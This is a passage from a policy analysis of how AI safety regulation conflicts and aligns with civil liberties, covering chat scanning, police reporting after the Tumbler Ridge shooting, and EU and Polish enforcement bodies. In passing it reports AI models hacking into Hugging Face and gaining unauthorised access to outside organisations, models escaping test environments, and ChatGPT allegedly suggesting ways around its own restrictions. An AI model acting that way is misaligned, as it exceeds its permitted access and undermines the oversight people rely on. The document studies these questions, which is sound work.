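Before that year was up, a new Europol regulation came into force on 28 June 2022. It gave the agency 18 months to sort incoming data, with a possible extension to three years. It also let Europol go on using older data under the new rules if the countries or bodies that had supplied it agreed. This defeated much of the order's purpose, because Europol could now legally keep much of the data that the order would have required it to delete. The legislation as a whole wasn't a reaction to the order, since the European Commission had proposed wider powers for Europol in December 2020.

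The EDPS asked the EU's General Court in September 2022 to annul those rules, arguing that legislators had undermined its independence by retroactively overriding its decision. A year later the court dismissed the case as inadmissible. EU law required the EDPS to show that the rules directly concerned it, and the court held that they did not, so it never decided whether they were lawful. The EDPS appealed to the Court of Justice.

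The argument against the six-month limit had merit. Investigators may need months to learn which people in a seized server's data are relevant, so the limit could force them to delete evidence in a complicated case. Legislators are entitled to decide that police need longer. But they did so retroactively, which is more worrying because any agency that loses to its regulator can then hope for a new law before it has to comply.

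Data protection lost to security in both the Europol case and the Afghan case. In the Europol case, the EDPS investigated and published an order, which elected politicians had to vote openly to override. One ICO official made a similar choice in private in the Afghan case, and the public found out more than a year later. A separate rights body makes such conflicts much easier to see, though it may not win more often.

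### When a combined regulator would neglect each duty

Under the multitask theory, managers of a combined AI regulator would favour rights work in quiet years and safety work after a serious accident. In a quiet year, the rights staff can report how many complaints they resolved and how many people got a remedy, but the safety staff have little to report because nobody can count the attacks they prevented. After a serious accident, parliament and the press will want to know why the regulator failed to prevent it and what will stop the next one. Managers would then pay less attention to the people whose rights the new safety measures affect.

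The history of the Minerals Management Service supports the first half of the prediction. Before the Deepwater Horizon blowout in 2010, the US had gone decades without an offshore well blowout of similar scale, and politicians were more interested in how much oil the industry could produce. The record of data protection authorities offers weaker support, since many put complaints ahead of looking for hidden problems.

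Recent AI policy fits the prediction much less well. There has been no AI catastrophe, yet the EU delayed most of the AI Act's protections for individuals while the safety work went ahead. Legislators made that choice, so it is weak evidence of what a regulator's managers would do, but it shows that prevention can attract plenty of political support before any disaster. Smaller incidents, such as the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, probably help by keeping the danger in the news. The prediction may fit better if AI goes several years without a frightening incident, because a government looking for savings would then be more likely to cut an expensive testing team.

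What governments do after disasters gives the second half good support. The US government took about a month to announce the end of the Minerals Management Service. Congress passed the Patriot Act, which greatly expanded surveillance powers, about six weeks after the attacks of September 2001. The Afghan leak is a smaller example. The super-injunction was meant to protect lives, but it stopped the ministry from telling people that their details had leaked, which data protection law would normally have required.

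The Europol dispute fits this pattern less well, because protections for rights weakened without any single incident to explain it. Police forces wanted the data every year and had ministers to argue for them. Italy's block on ChatGPT doesn't fit either, because a data leak led the Italian authority to enforce rights more strictly.

A better prediction is that a regulator's attention follows its most recent public failure. It will work harder on rights after a privacy scandal and on safety after a cyberattack. A combined regulator would then neglect each duty in turn, which is better than neglecting one permanently. The greatest danger would come from failures that stay secret, like the Afghan leak, or that build up too slowly to cause a scandal. Secret failures could be common in AI, because the evidence about dangerous capabilities will often be classified or commercially confidential.

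Better measurement would help the regulator assess its safety work in years without a disaster. It could publish how many advanced models it tested, how many serious faults it found and how often developers fixed them. It could also have outsiders occasionally plant a known flaw in a model to see whether the testers find it. This would measure the testers' skill and be harder to manipulate than a count of tests, which staff could raise by choosing easy ones.

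After an accident, the law could require the regulator to publish how many people each emergency measure affects and when the measure will end. Whenever the regulator decides not to investigate a secret case, it should write down its reasons that day, however highly classified they are, and an outside reviewer with the right clearance should read them within a few weeks.

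## Where AI safety and civil liberties conflict and where they agree

Even a regulator that gave safety and civil liberties equal attention would have to decide on some safety measures that restrict people's rights. Most of these decisions concern the people who use AI models. Measures aimed at AI companies usually help with both safety and civil liberties.

Article 52 of the EU Charter sets the standard test for such decisions. A restriction on a fundamental right must have a basis in law and leave the essence of the right intact. It must also be necessary, meaning that no less intrusive measure would work as well, and proportionate, meaning that its benefit justifies the harm to the people it affects.

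### Scanning conversations

A safety regulator wants AI companies to notice when someone uses a model to plan an attack or make a weapon, which they can hardly do without examining conversations. This intrudes on every user's privacy. People ask chatbots about their illnesses, their marriages and crimes they would never commit, and may stop if they think somebody is reading.

AI companies already scan their users' activity. In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account, and the company banned it after a human review, according to a letter from OpenAI's vice president of global policy to the Canadian government (O'Leary, 2026). OpenAI did not tell the police. On 10 February 2026 Van Rootselaar killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, six of them at the local secondary school, and then killed herself.

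The EU's Digital Services Act bars governments from imposing a general duty on online intermediaries to monitor what their users store or send, though it is unclear how far this covers chatbots. One reason for caution about such a duty is that even a very accurate detector can flag mostly harmless people when dangerous users are rare. Suppose a model has a billion users, 1,000 of them dangerous, and a detector catches 99% of the dangerous users and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It would flag 990 dangerous people and about a million harmless ones, so only about one flag in 1,000 would be correct.

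A second check changes this a great deal. Each check multiplies the odds that a flagged user is dangerous by a simple ratio, the share of dangerous users it passes on divided by the share of harmless users it passes on. The detector's ratio is 99% to 0.1%, or 990, which raises the odds from 1 in a million to about 1 in 1,000. If a second automated check passes on 95% of the dangerous users and 1% of the harmless ones, it multiplies the odds by another 95. Human reviewers can then read what is left:

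| Stage | Dangerous users still flagged | Harmless users still flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | 990 | About 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| Second automated check | 941 | 10,000 | 9% |
| Human review, strict (passes on 90% of dangerous, 1% of harmless) | 846 | 100 | 89% |
| Human review, loose (passes on 99% of dangerous, 5% of harmless) | 931 | 500 | 65% |

The gain depends on the two automated checks making different mistakes. If thriller writers fool both, the second might still flag 30% of the harmless users, and only about one flag in 320 would be right. Every extra check also misses some dangerous people. With strict human review, the company misses 154 of the original 1,000.

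The second automated check also protects privacy, because it reduces the number of people whose conversations strangers read from about a million to 11,000. At half an hour per person, 11,000 would occupy three or four reviewers for a year, and a million would occupy more than 300.

The necessity test also points to training the model to refuse, which needs less scanning. If a model won't help anybody plan a shooting, the company doesn't need to identify who is asking. But refusals are unreliable. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT allegedly suggested ways around its own restrictions after OpenAI banned Van Rootselaar's first account, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). A company will probably need both refusals and scanning, but a regulator should ask how well the refusals work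 before it demands more scanning.

### Reporting users to the police

The detector worked in the Tumbler Ridge case, and the dispute is about what OpenAI did next. O'Leary wrote that the company had not identified credible and imminent planning, which was its threshold for telling the police. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the victims' families, survivors, the provincial government and the school district have brought 41 lawsuits in California. The plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed the account believed the threat was credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities.

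OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police, the broadcaster DW reported. The company has also loosened its reporting threshold, so it may now report somebody who has not discussed a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would report the 2025 account if it found the account today. In court, however, OpenAI argues that it had no legal duty to warn anybody.

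One of the plaintiffs, Mark Stacey, compares ChatGPT to a psychotherapist because California's courts require therapists to protect people their patients threaten. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed therapist. The better objection is probably that a therapist knows a few dozen patients personally, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users and mostly sees text. California's statute also limits therapists' liability to serious threats against a reasonably identifiable victim, and OpenAI's new threshold already goes further.

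The last two rows of the table show that with a looser threshold, the company reports 85 more dangerous people and 400 more harmless ones. This may be worthwhile if it prevents a school shooting, but a visit from armed police can go badly wrong, especially for someone in a mental health crisis. People who fear such a visit may also stop telling anyone about violent thoughts.

Three weeks after the shooting, Canada's Privacy Commissioner, Dufresne (2026), said in *Building trust* that Canadians needed protection from imminent harm, but with "appropriate thresholds and safeguards" for their privacy. Neither he nor other privacy authorities argued that OpenAI should have kept quiet. His position is sensible, but he did not say where the threshold should be, which is the hard part. Laidlaw, a law professor who supports bringing AI platforms under Canada's online safety law, told The Logic that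 the government would have to define any threshold very narrowly.

People also disagree about who should decide. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian law clinic, British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called it unacceptable for companies to determine on their own whether to report such concerns. Some civil libertarians instead fear government control. *The danger of government-controlled Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, states that position in its title and remarks on how quickly the debate moved from gun control to OpenAI.

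Bill C-34, which Canada's government introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to act responsibly and adopt crisis protocols for self-harm, suicide or violence, according to paNOW's *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026). The founder of one AI safety group told the outlet that the bill's effectiveness would depend on how the details are worked out. In the EU, the Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens somebody's life or safety. It is unclear how far this duty, like the ban on general monitoring, applies to chatbots.

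A combined regulator could set the threshold for reporting and check the results. It should require companies to record why they did or didn't report each serious case, and collect figures from the police on how many reports were justified. It should also be able to penalise careless reports as well as missed ones. American banks file millions of suspicious-transaction reports a year, partly because they have far more to fear from missing one than from filing too many. AI companies would also report too much if they were penalised only for missed reports.

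### Keeping logs for investigators

Investigators need records of what a model did and what its user asked. But the GDPR allows an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for a stated purpose, and to keep it only as long as that purpose requires. A company that stored every conversation in case a user later proved dangerous would have trouble meeting either rule. It would also create an attractive target for hackers and governments.

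The AI Act's postponed duties for high-risk systems include keeping automatic logs for at least six months, unless data protection law provides otherwise. Six months would have been too short in the Tumbler Ridge case, where OpenAI banned the account eight months before the attack.

In May 2025 a US judge in a copyright case ordered OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including many that users had tried to erase. The duty lasted until September. The proportionality test should prevent orders like this one, which kept the private conversations of a very large number of people for a dispute over newspaper articles. A better rule would let companies delete most conversations fairly quickly but require them to preserve an account's records once they have flagged it for serious violence. That rule would cover far fewer people and would have preserved the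 Tumbler Ridge evidence.

OpenAI has used privacy law to defend itself in a separate dispute over that evidence. British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to share the chat history with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*). OpenAI later asked the California court to keep the records sealed, partly under federal communications privacy law. The judge rejected this argument and ordered the records released with most of the redactions removed, The News International reported on 6 December. For the judge, a central issue was how ChatGPT had interacted with a user who had identified herself as a minor with mental health difficulties.

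Other people named in the conversations may have an interest in keeping them private. But the user was dead, and OpenAI had an interest in keeping its chatbot's replies out of the newspapers. A regulator should therefore be sceptical when a company cites its users' privacy to justify withholding evidence about its product.

The province's privacy authority is itself trying to get the records. It asked OpenAI about its policies and how its applications interacted with Van Rootselaar, opened an inquiry in June after the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce documents. OpenAI has challenged the order in court, according to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). The inquiry covers whether ChatGPT used personal data appropriately in its replies, including whether they may have influenced someone's behaviour. A body that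 usually limits the use of personal data is therefore using privacy law to conduct something close to a safety investigation.

The same authority had investigated OpenAI jointly with three others and found that the company had collected too much personal information to train its models (Dufresne, 2026, *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation*). The two inquiries are consistent because in both the authority is examining what the company does with people's data, and neither requires the company to watch its users more closely.

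### Identity checks

Bans are easy to evade if a company doesn't know who its customers are. Van Rootselaar had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public. An identity check would make evasion harder, but it would also end anonymous use for journalists, people hiding from a violent partner, and people asking about embarrassing subjects. The company or its contractor would also have to handle identity documents, which are a target for thieves.

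The strength of the case for identity checks depends on what the customer is buying. In April 2025 OpenAI began asking organisations that use some of its advanced models through its developer interface to verify themselves with a government-issued identity document. Such checks are easier to justify than checking everyone who wants help with a letter. Checks on customers who rent thousands of AI chips are easier still to justify, because nearly all of these customers are companies and few people need that much computing power for personal use.

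Identity checks can also reduce scanning. Suppose a company offers its most dangerous capabilities to only a million verified users, and 50 of the 1,000 dangerous people get through the check. The detector from the earlier example would flag 49 or 50 of them and about 1,000 harmless users, so one flag in 21 would be right instead of one in 1,000. The other 999 million users could use a weaker model with less monitoring and no identity check. A regulator that considered the two measures separately might miss this and require both for everyone.

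### Publishing model weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, as DeepSeek did, anyone can remove the model's safeguards, and no regulator can recall the copies. A safety regulator may therefore want to stop a developer from publishing the weights of a model that could help with weapons.

Such a ban restricts freedom of expression and scientific research, both of which the Charter protects. Researchers use published weights to look for bias, security flaws and leaked personal data without needing the developer's permission. Running a model at home is also the most private way to use AI, since no company can read the conversations.

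Governments have so far been cautious about restricting open models. A US export rule of January 2025 would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published ones, and the government withdrew it in May before companies had to comply. The AI Act excuses open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose a systemic risk. US courts have held that source code can be protected speech, but the status of weights is less clear. According to McIntyre, OpenAI argues in the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits that conversations with chatbots deserve the same constitutional protection as books and video games. If the courts accept this, restrictions on models will probably become harder to defend in the US.

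A ban could pass the necessity test if the regulator showed that a particular model gave substantially more help with a weapon than the models people can already download. The regulator would also have to explain why milder measures would not work, such as removing dangerous biology from the training data or giving vetted researchers access first. A ban achieves very little once an equally capable model is available elsewhere, so any ban should come up for review every few months. But the regulator has to decide before the model is published, when its evidence is weakest, because a later decision would be useless.

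### Keeping dangerous test results secret

A detailed report on how testers got a model to help design a pathogen could help somebody make one, so a safety regulator has good reason to keep such results secret. But the Charter requires EU institutions to give reasons for their decisions. Without those reasons, the developer can't challenge an order, and the public can't judge whether the regulator is too cautious or too lenient. An Irish court cancelled the order against TikTok's data transfers partly because the authority had not explained it properly.

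The EU courts have faced this problem in terrorism cases. In *Kadi* (2013), the Court of Justice held that a person on a sanctions list must get at least a summary of the reasons, and that judges can examine the secret evidence themselves. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI signed in September 2025, takes a similar approach to companies' safety documents. Developers may remove passages to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, but they must describe and justify what they removed as far as they safely can, and keep the full text for five years.

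A combined regulator could publish decisions that describe the kind of danger it found, how serious it was and how confident the testers were, but leave out the method. The developer usually already has the model and can see the full results. The necessity test applies to each passage, so the regulator can withhold a dangerous method but must publish a finding that merely embarrasses it or the company. Someone outside the regulator has to check what it withholds, because the Afghan data leak showed how easily secrecy can also hide a regulator's own inaction.

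### Tools that serve both duties

Much of what a safety regulator needs from companies is also useful for protecting rights:

| Tool | Use for preventing catastrophes | Use for protecting rights |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Shows how the developer tested a model and what it found | Shows what personal data went into training and why a system rejected someone |
| Access to models | Lets testers look for dangerous capabilities and hidden behaviour | Lets testers compare how a model treats different groups |
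| Incident reports | Warn other companies and the authorities | Reveal that an apparently isolated mistake has affected many people |
| Outside audits | Check the developer's own safety claims | Check claims about bias and privacy |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Brings out risks that managers ignored | Brings out abuses that the victims can't see |

According to Wiewiórowski's *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act* (2026), the Act already requires national authorities that supervise AI products to tell fundamental rights bodies about serious incidents, and it lets those bodies request information about high-risk systems when they need it. Wiewiórowski heads the EDPS, which holds both roles for the EU's own institutions. He adds that even within one body, access to information must be limited to what is strictly necessary and must respect confidentiality. An incident report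 may contain a user's private conversations, and the complaints team is not automatically entitled to read them just because the safety team needs them.

His speech also shows why documentation needs audits. Before the AI Act's bans took effect in February 2025, the EDPS asked the EU's institutions to check whether they used any prohibited AI and report back. None reported any. They may well have had none, but an institution that did use prohibited AI would have had little reason to volunteer it.

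EU whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, and SB 53 protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks. These laws suit an engineer whose employer has hidden a bad test result better than they suit the reviewers in the Tumbler Ridge case. An employee who calls the police about a user discloses that person's private conversations and could be wrong about the danger. A law could let such employees go to the regulator, which would have staff on call to decide quickly whether the police need to know.

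### Does the conflict grow with the danger?

Dufresne, the Canadian commissioner, says that protecting privacy and serving the public interest are not a zero-sum game. The shared tools support his view for most of a regulator's daily work, since a company has no fundamental right to hide a dangerous model's test results from the authorities. Careful design makes even the measures aimed at users less intrusive, for example by adding an automated check or requiring fewer customers to prove their identity.

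Mei and Sag (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Rights-Based AI Regulation* that EU digital law mainly manages risk and preserves stability, even where it uses the language of rights. If they are right, the safety and civil liberties halves of a combined regulator would use similar methods, since both would estimate a harm and choose a measure to match. But a regulator that treats a right as only one interest among several will override it whenever the risk on the other side looks large enough.

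The detector example shows how this could happen. Suppose the police search the home of everyone the first detector flags, about a million people, and each of the 990 correct flags prevents an attack. If each attack would have killed eight people, the searches save one life for every 126 homes. If each were a biological attack that would have killed 100,000, they save about 99 lives per home, and searching a million innocent families starts to look proportionate. The estimate of harm has changed but the detector's accuracy has not, and the public may be unable to check that estimate because the evidence is secret.

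Safety and civil liberties conflict most when the danger is greatest, or when officials believe it is. EU law allows more surveillance in such cases, within limits. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court of Justice held that governments may not order telecoms companies to keep everyone's traffic and location data to fight ordinary crime. They may do so in response to a serious threat to national security that is genuine and present or foreseeable, but the order must be limited in time and open to review by a court or independent body.

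An AI law should include similar limits that apply however large the predicted harm is. Emergency scanning should end after a fixed period unless an independent judge renews it, and the company and the police should delete the data of people they have cleared. A combined regulator could have its safety and rights staff draft the detailed rules together in a quiet year. A safety agency writing them alone in the week after an attack would probably ask for much broader powers.

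## Ways of dividing safety and rights work among AI regulators

Whether safety and rights staff ever draft emergency rules together depends largely on where a government has put them. Several arrangements already exist, and people have proposed others. The questions for each are who holds the two duties, who decides when they conflict, whom people can sue over the decision, and who is independent of whom.

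### The AI Office's powers and first steps

The EU's AI Office, which is responsible for both safety and rights in overseeing the most advanced models, is the closest thing to a combined regulator now operating. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act let the Commission, acting through the office, demand documents, test a model and obtain access to it, including its source code if necessary. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce a risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also fine the developer up to 3% of turnover, and that refusing a request for information is enough to incur a fine.

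So far the office appears to have used only the mildest of these powers, the request for information. Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that Commission officials said on 31 July 2026, two days before the powers took effect, that they were already talking to OpenAI and Anthropic about hacking by the companies' models. In August the office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies, by Mills's count. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

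The office has also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about two incidents from the summer. In one, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had volunteered some documents, but the office judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

It is unclear whether the Act covers models that escape from a testing environment, as Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) notes. The doubt probably comes from Article 2, which excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. If that exclusion applies, the office could do little about a dangerous model until a company started selling it. The Commission is more confident. Its spokesman said in September that the Act was "fully enforced"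 and that it was high time for developers to get their models under control, Cornelißen reported.

Rights have been much less prominent in these first months. Virkkunen's public descriptions of the requests mention security, outside evaluation, monitoring of how people use models, and copyright, but not discrimination or privacy. This is thin evidence, because she was only summarising, but outside pressure also favours safety work. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its powers early, wants the office to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models, perhaps starting with cyber risks. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports her argument that regulators should not neglect biological risks or loss of control just because no visible accident has occurred. That is good advice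 for a small safety team, but following it will leave the office little time to deal with a model that treats job applicants unfairly.

The office's complaint channels may add to the imbalance. According to the European Commission, members of the public can complain about the AI systems that the office supervises, while businesses that build on general-purpose models can complain about those models through a separate channel. Someone harmed by a model inside another company's product has to go to a national authority. The office will therefore learn about many rights violations second-hand or not at all.

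When safety and rights conflict, the Commission's leaders decide. A developer can challenge the decision in the EU courts, but a member of the public who thinks the office has ignored a danger will rarely have standing to sue. The Commission's other interests can also affect the office's decisions. In July 2026, after the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under its competition rules for digital markets, President Trump warned that the EU would pay "a very big price". *Europe's Digital Rules Need an Independent Enforcer* (Zenner and Koomen, 2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had personally delayed a different Google fine earlier that year, after the competition department had already prepared it. A decision about a dangerous model could be delayed in the same way.

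### Poland's new commission

Poland has created a new national AI body, the Commission for the Development and Safety of Artificial Intelligence (KRiBSI). *Building a centralised national AI authority* (2026), a study by the European think tank interface, reports that only Poland and Lithuania chose a single market surveillance authority. Lithuania gave the job to its existing telecoms regulator. The AI Office still oversees general-purpose models, so KRiBSI covers much less catastrophic risk than a full combined regulator would. But it must protect both safety and fundamental rights across almost every use of AI in Poland.

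Dziennik Ustaw's *Ustawa z dnia 3 lipca 2026 r. o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026) set up KRiBSI with seven members: a chair, two deputies, and one member each from the regulators for competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms. They decide by simple majority in an open vote, and the chair breaks ties. The data protection authority has no seat. Like government ministries, it and the other bodies that protect fundamental rights may attend meetings but not vote. The specialists in rights can therefore speak but not vote when safety or economic growth conflicts with somebody's rights.

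The chair has fairly strong protection, more than the AI Act requires. The Sejm, the lower house of parliament, appoints the chair for five years with the Senate's consent. It can dismiss the chair only on listed grounds, such as a criminal conviction, a prohibited outside job or an illness lasting more than three months.

The staff have much less protection. In September 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs planned a separate office with 100 staff and a budget of about €105 million over ten years. The Ministry of Finance objected to the cost. The compromise gave KRiBSI a unit of 70 people inside the digital ministry and about €65 million. A late draft also moved control over the unit's personnel from KRiBSI's chair to the ministry's top civil servant. The final law declares the officials independent when they work for KRiBSI, but the ministry still employs them. The ministry also runs public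 digital services, so KRiBSI may one day have to investigate it.

The Court of Justice ruled against a very similar arrangement in Austria, where the data protection commission's staff belonged to the Chancellery. The AI Act's general rule on independence is looser, so that precedent probably doesn't apply to most of KRiBSI's work. But the supervisor of AI used by the police, border guards and courts must meet the stricter conditions of Article 74(8), which include having staff under its own exclusive direction. If KRiBSI supervises those systems, its use of borrowed officials could give a defendant or a campaign group grounds for a challenge.

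The law also excludes the activities of Poland's intelligence and security services. The prime minister, or the minister who coordinates the services, checks how they use AI. A person whom a secret service wrongly flags using AI therefore has to rely on the politicians in charge of that service.

Another provision could distort KRiBSI's priorities. For a fee of 150 złoty, about €35, a company can ask for a binding opinion on how the rules apply to its product. KRiBSI has 30 days to reply, or 60 in complicated cases. If it misses the deadline, the company's own interpretation counts as the official opinion. This gives small businesses certainty, but managers short of staff will answer these requests before almost anything else. A company with a doubtful interpretation could also file its request in a busy month, hoping that KRiBSI misses the deadline.

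KRiBSI's first chair is Pamela Krzypkowska, a computer scientist. She was a deputy director at the digital ministry and, a few days before the public hearing, the only candidate (Łozińska, *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*, 2026). Twenty-two civil society organisations had asked parliament to name the candidates and question them in public (Sieć Obywatelska Watchdog, *Apel o jawny wybór przewodniczącego KRiBSI*, 2026). The hearing took place on 15 September, and the Sejm appointed Krzypkowska three days later (Rzeczpospolita, *Sejm*, 2026).

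Her early plans are better for rights than this background might suggest. She told the hearing that KRiBSI would first inspect systems that assess employees' emotions and apps that "undress" people in photographs, as Rzeczpospolita's *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie* (2026) reported. Loss of control seems to worry her less. In Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026), an interview published as the first complaints were arriving, she called talk of AI agents taking control anthropomorphism, because people write the agents' software. KRiBSI has since held its first meeting and opened online services for complaints and opinions, according to its website. It is too early to judge KRiBSI's independence by its results.

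### Data protection authorities with AI duties

The AI Act gave an existing rights authority, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), responsibility for product checks on AI systems that the EU's own institutions use. The EDPS is now also the market surveillance authority for these systems, and only it can fine the institutions for breaking the Act.

The EDPS regards data protection and AI supervision as different kinds of work. Its secretary general, Leonardo Cervera-Navas, argued in 2024 that data protection authorities are almost constitutional bodies because they uphold a fundamental right, while AI supervision is closer to checking products. Andrews (2024) reports in *AIGG 2024* that Cervera-Navas concluded authorities should treat the two as separate duties. The distinction matters in practice because a product inspector normally helps a manufacturer comply, while a rights authority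 may have to tell the police to stop using a system.

The EDPS has acted on this view. Its head, Wiewiórowski, says it created an AI unit that is organisationally independent of its data protection staff and has its own head. It has also considered changing its rules of procedure to govern how the two sides cooperate. The arrangement has odd results. The EDPS must tell fundamental rights bodies about serious incidents, and its list of those bodies includes the EDPS itself. It also certifies some biometric systems before the institutions may use them, so it could approve a facial recognition system, supervise it, and then have to decide whether it violates people's privacy.

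An authority that has approved a system will be reluctant to admit later that the approval was a mistake. The separate unit reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, since the same Supervisor leads both sides. The EDPS's tone has also changed. It once ordered Europol to delete data, while its AI unit has prepared for its new role with study visits to Europol and calls its approach cooperative and favourable to innovation. The change may only reflect an early stage, when supervised bodies still need advice.

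The Netherlands has given its data protection authority a coordinating role. In 2023 the authority set up a department that gathers evidence about harmful algorithms from other regulators and publishes regular reports on the risks. The department cannot give other regulators orders. It was created after a scandal in which the tax office wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly with the help of a risk-scoring algorithm. In November 2024 the authority and the Dutch regulator for digital infrastructure advised the government that the two of them should coordinate AI supervision together, while sector regulators continue to supervise the fields they know best.

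The main attraction of this arrangement is that the authority keeps its older powers. It used them in 2021 to fine the tax office €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory use of data in the benefits system. A coordinator that can fine a ministry under the law it already enforces has some influence, even without authority over the other regulators. But it may hesitate to criticise a regulator whose cooperation it needs.

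### Thousands of national authorities

Most EU countries have spread the work among existing regulators. According to interface, in early 2026 nine countries had designated their authorities for the AI Act, ten had proposals, and eight had announced nothing formal. Of the 19 with a plan, 17 had divided market surveillance among several bodies. France planned to use 14 and Ireland 13, while Germany and Hungary chose two each. Many countries were late in designating authorities, and *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) lists this delay as one of the reasons for the AI omnibus.

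*There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*, an article by the law firm CMS, gives a much larger total. It seems to count every office that checks a type of product that may contain AI, from toys to lifts, including Greece's recycling agency and a regional inspectorate in Madeira. Under certain conditions, all of them could ask for the source code of a high-risk system, though few could understand it.

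CMS argues that a single regulator is impossible because AI is now part of every industry. Nobody can supervise a bank without supervising the bank's AI. This is a strong argument for leaving medical devices to medical regulators. It is much weaker for models that could help with a cyberattack on any industry, because no sector regulator has relevant experience with them.

The EU also has 208 separate bodies that protect fundamental rights under Article 77 of the Act. They include data protection authorities, equality bodies and ombudsmen. Belgium, Germany and Spain list 20 each, and Hungary and Latvia list one each. These bodies keep their existing powers. The Act's original text also let them ask a market surveillance authority to arrange a technical test if the documents they obtained were not enough to determine whether a high-risk system had violated someone's rights.

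This is probably the best mechanism in the Act for combining safety expertise with independent protection of rights, because an equality body can get a system tested without employing engineers. But it has two large gaps. First, it covers high-risk systems but not general-purpose models, so equality bodies can't use it to make the AI Office test a model for bias. Second, the postponed duties include producing most of the documentation that these bodies would ask to see, so until December 2027 they will often have a right to documents that companies don't have to write. ECNL, a civil liberties group that opposed the delay, also expects in *AI Omnibus* that companies will rush non-compliant systems onto the market before the deadline.

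Suppose a recruitment tool rejects a woman in Kraków because of her sex. A Polish firm built the tool on an American company's model. KRiBSI supervises the tool, the AI Office supervises the model, the Polish data protection authority supervises the use of her data, and an equality body can take up the discrimination. If the bias comes from the model, KRiBSI has to work with the AI Office, and in early 2026 there was no clear guidance on how the two would investigate jointly. Each body could reasonably tell her that another is responsible for the main problem.

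Having many bodies does let one check another. Italy's data protection authority has fined AgID, the government's digital agency, which is now the country's notifying authority under the AI Act and so approves the organisations that certify high-risk AI systems. A single body with both mandates would have had to investigate itself. But the data protection authority can punish AgID only for breaches of data protection law, so the fine doesn't mean that anyone outside the agency will check how well it does its AI work.

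| Arrangement | Who holds the duties | Who settles conflicts | Whom people can sue | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | One office holds both for general-purpose models | The Commission's leaders | The Commission, in the EU courts | From national governments, but not from the Commission |
| KRiBSI | One body holds both for most AI systems; data protection stays separate | A majority of seven members | KRiBSI, in the Polish courts | Chair well protected; staff work for a ministry |
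| EDPS | One authority, with separate units for AI and data protection | The Supervisor | The EDPS, in the EU courts | From all the institutions it supervises |
| Many national bodies | Product regulators check systems; Article 77 bodies protect rights | Usually nobody, unless a case reaches court | Each body for its own decisions | Varies; data protection authorities have the most |

### What finance learned from splitting its regulator

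Financial regulators have a similar pair of duties. Prudential regulators make sure banks don't collapse, which is rare but enormously costly, while conduct regulators make sure banks treat customers fairly and get a steady supply of complaints about unfair treatment.

Before the financial crisis, Britain made a single Financial Services Authority responsible for both the soundness of financial firms and the treatment of their customers. Its 2011 report on the failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland found that the authority had paid too little attention to banks' capital and liquidity. It had put a lot of effort into how firms treated their customers. In the United States, Congress concluded that the Federal Reserve had neglected consumers. A combined financial regulator can therefore neglect either duty, and which one seems to depend on the regulator's history and on what politicians ask about.

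In 2013 Britain split financial regulation between the Prudential Regulation Authority, which is part of the Bank of England, and the Financial Conduct Authority. The law requires them to coordinate, but if they can't agree, the prudential regulator can order the conduct regulator not to take a step that would endanger the financial system. It normally has to publish the order. A rule like this settles a dispute quickly and lets outsiders see that one duty has overridden the other.

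An AI law should not copy the veto unchanged. A safety agency's forecast of an AI catastrophe may rest on secret evidence that nobody else can check, whereas a bank's finances can be measured. A safer rule would let the safety body overrule the rights body for a few weeks, after which it would have to persuade a court.

Norway integrated financial supervision down to the level of individual inspectors, making the same people responsible for both banks and insurers. According to research that interface cites, the loss of specialist knowledge outweighed the gain in consistency. If inspectors struggled to cover both, a single AI team could hardly handle discrimination complaints and tests for biological weapons equally well.

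### Proposals to reorganise enforcement in the EU

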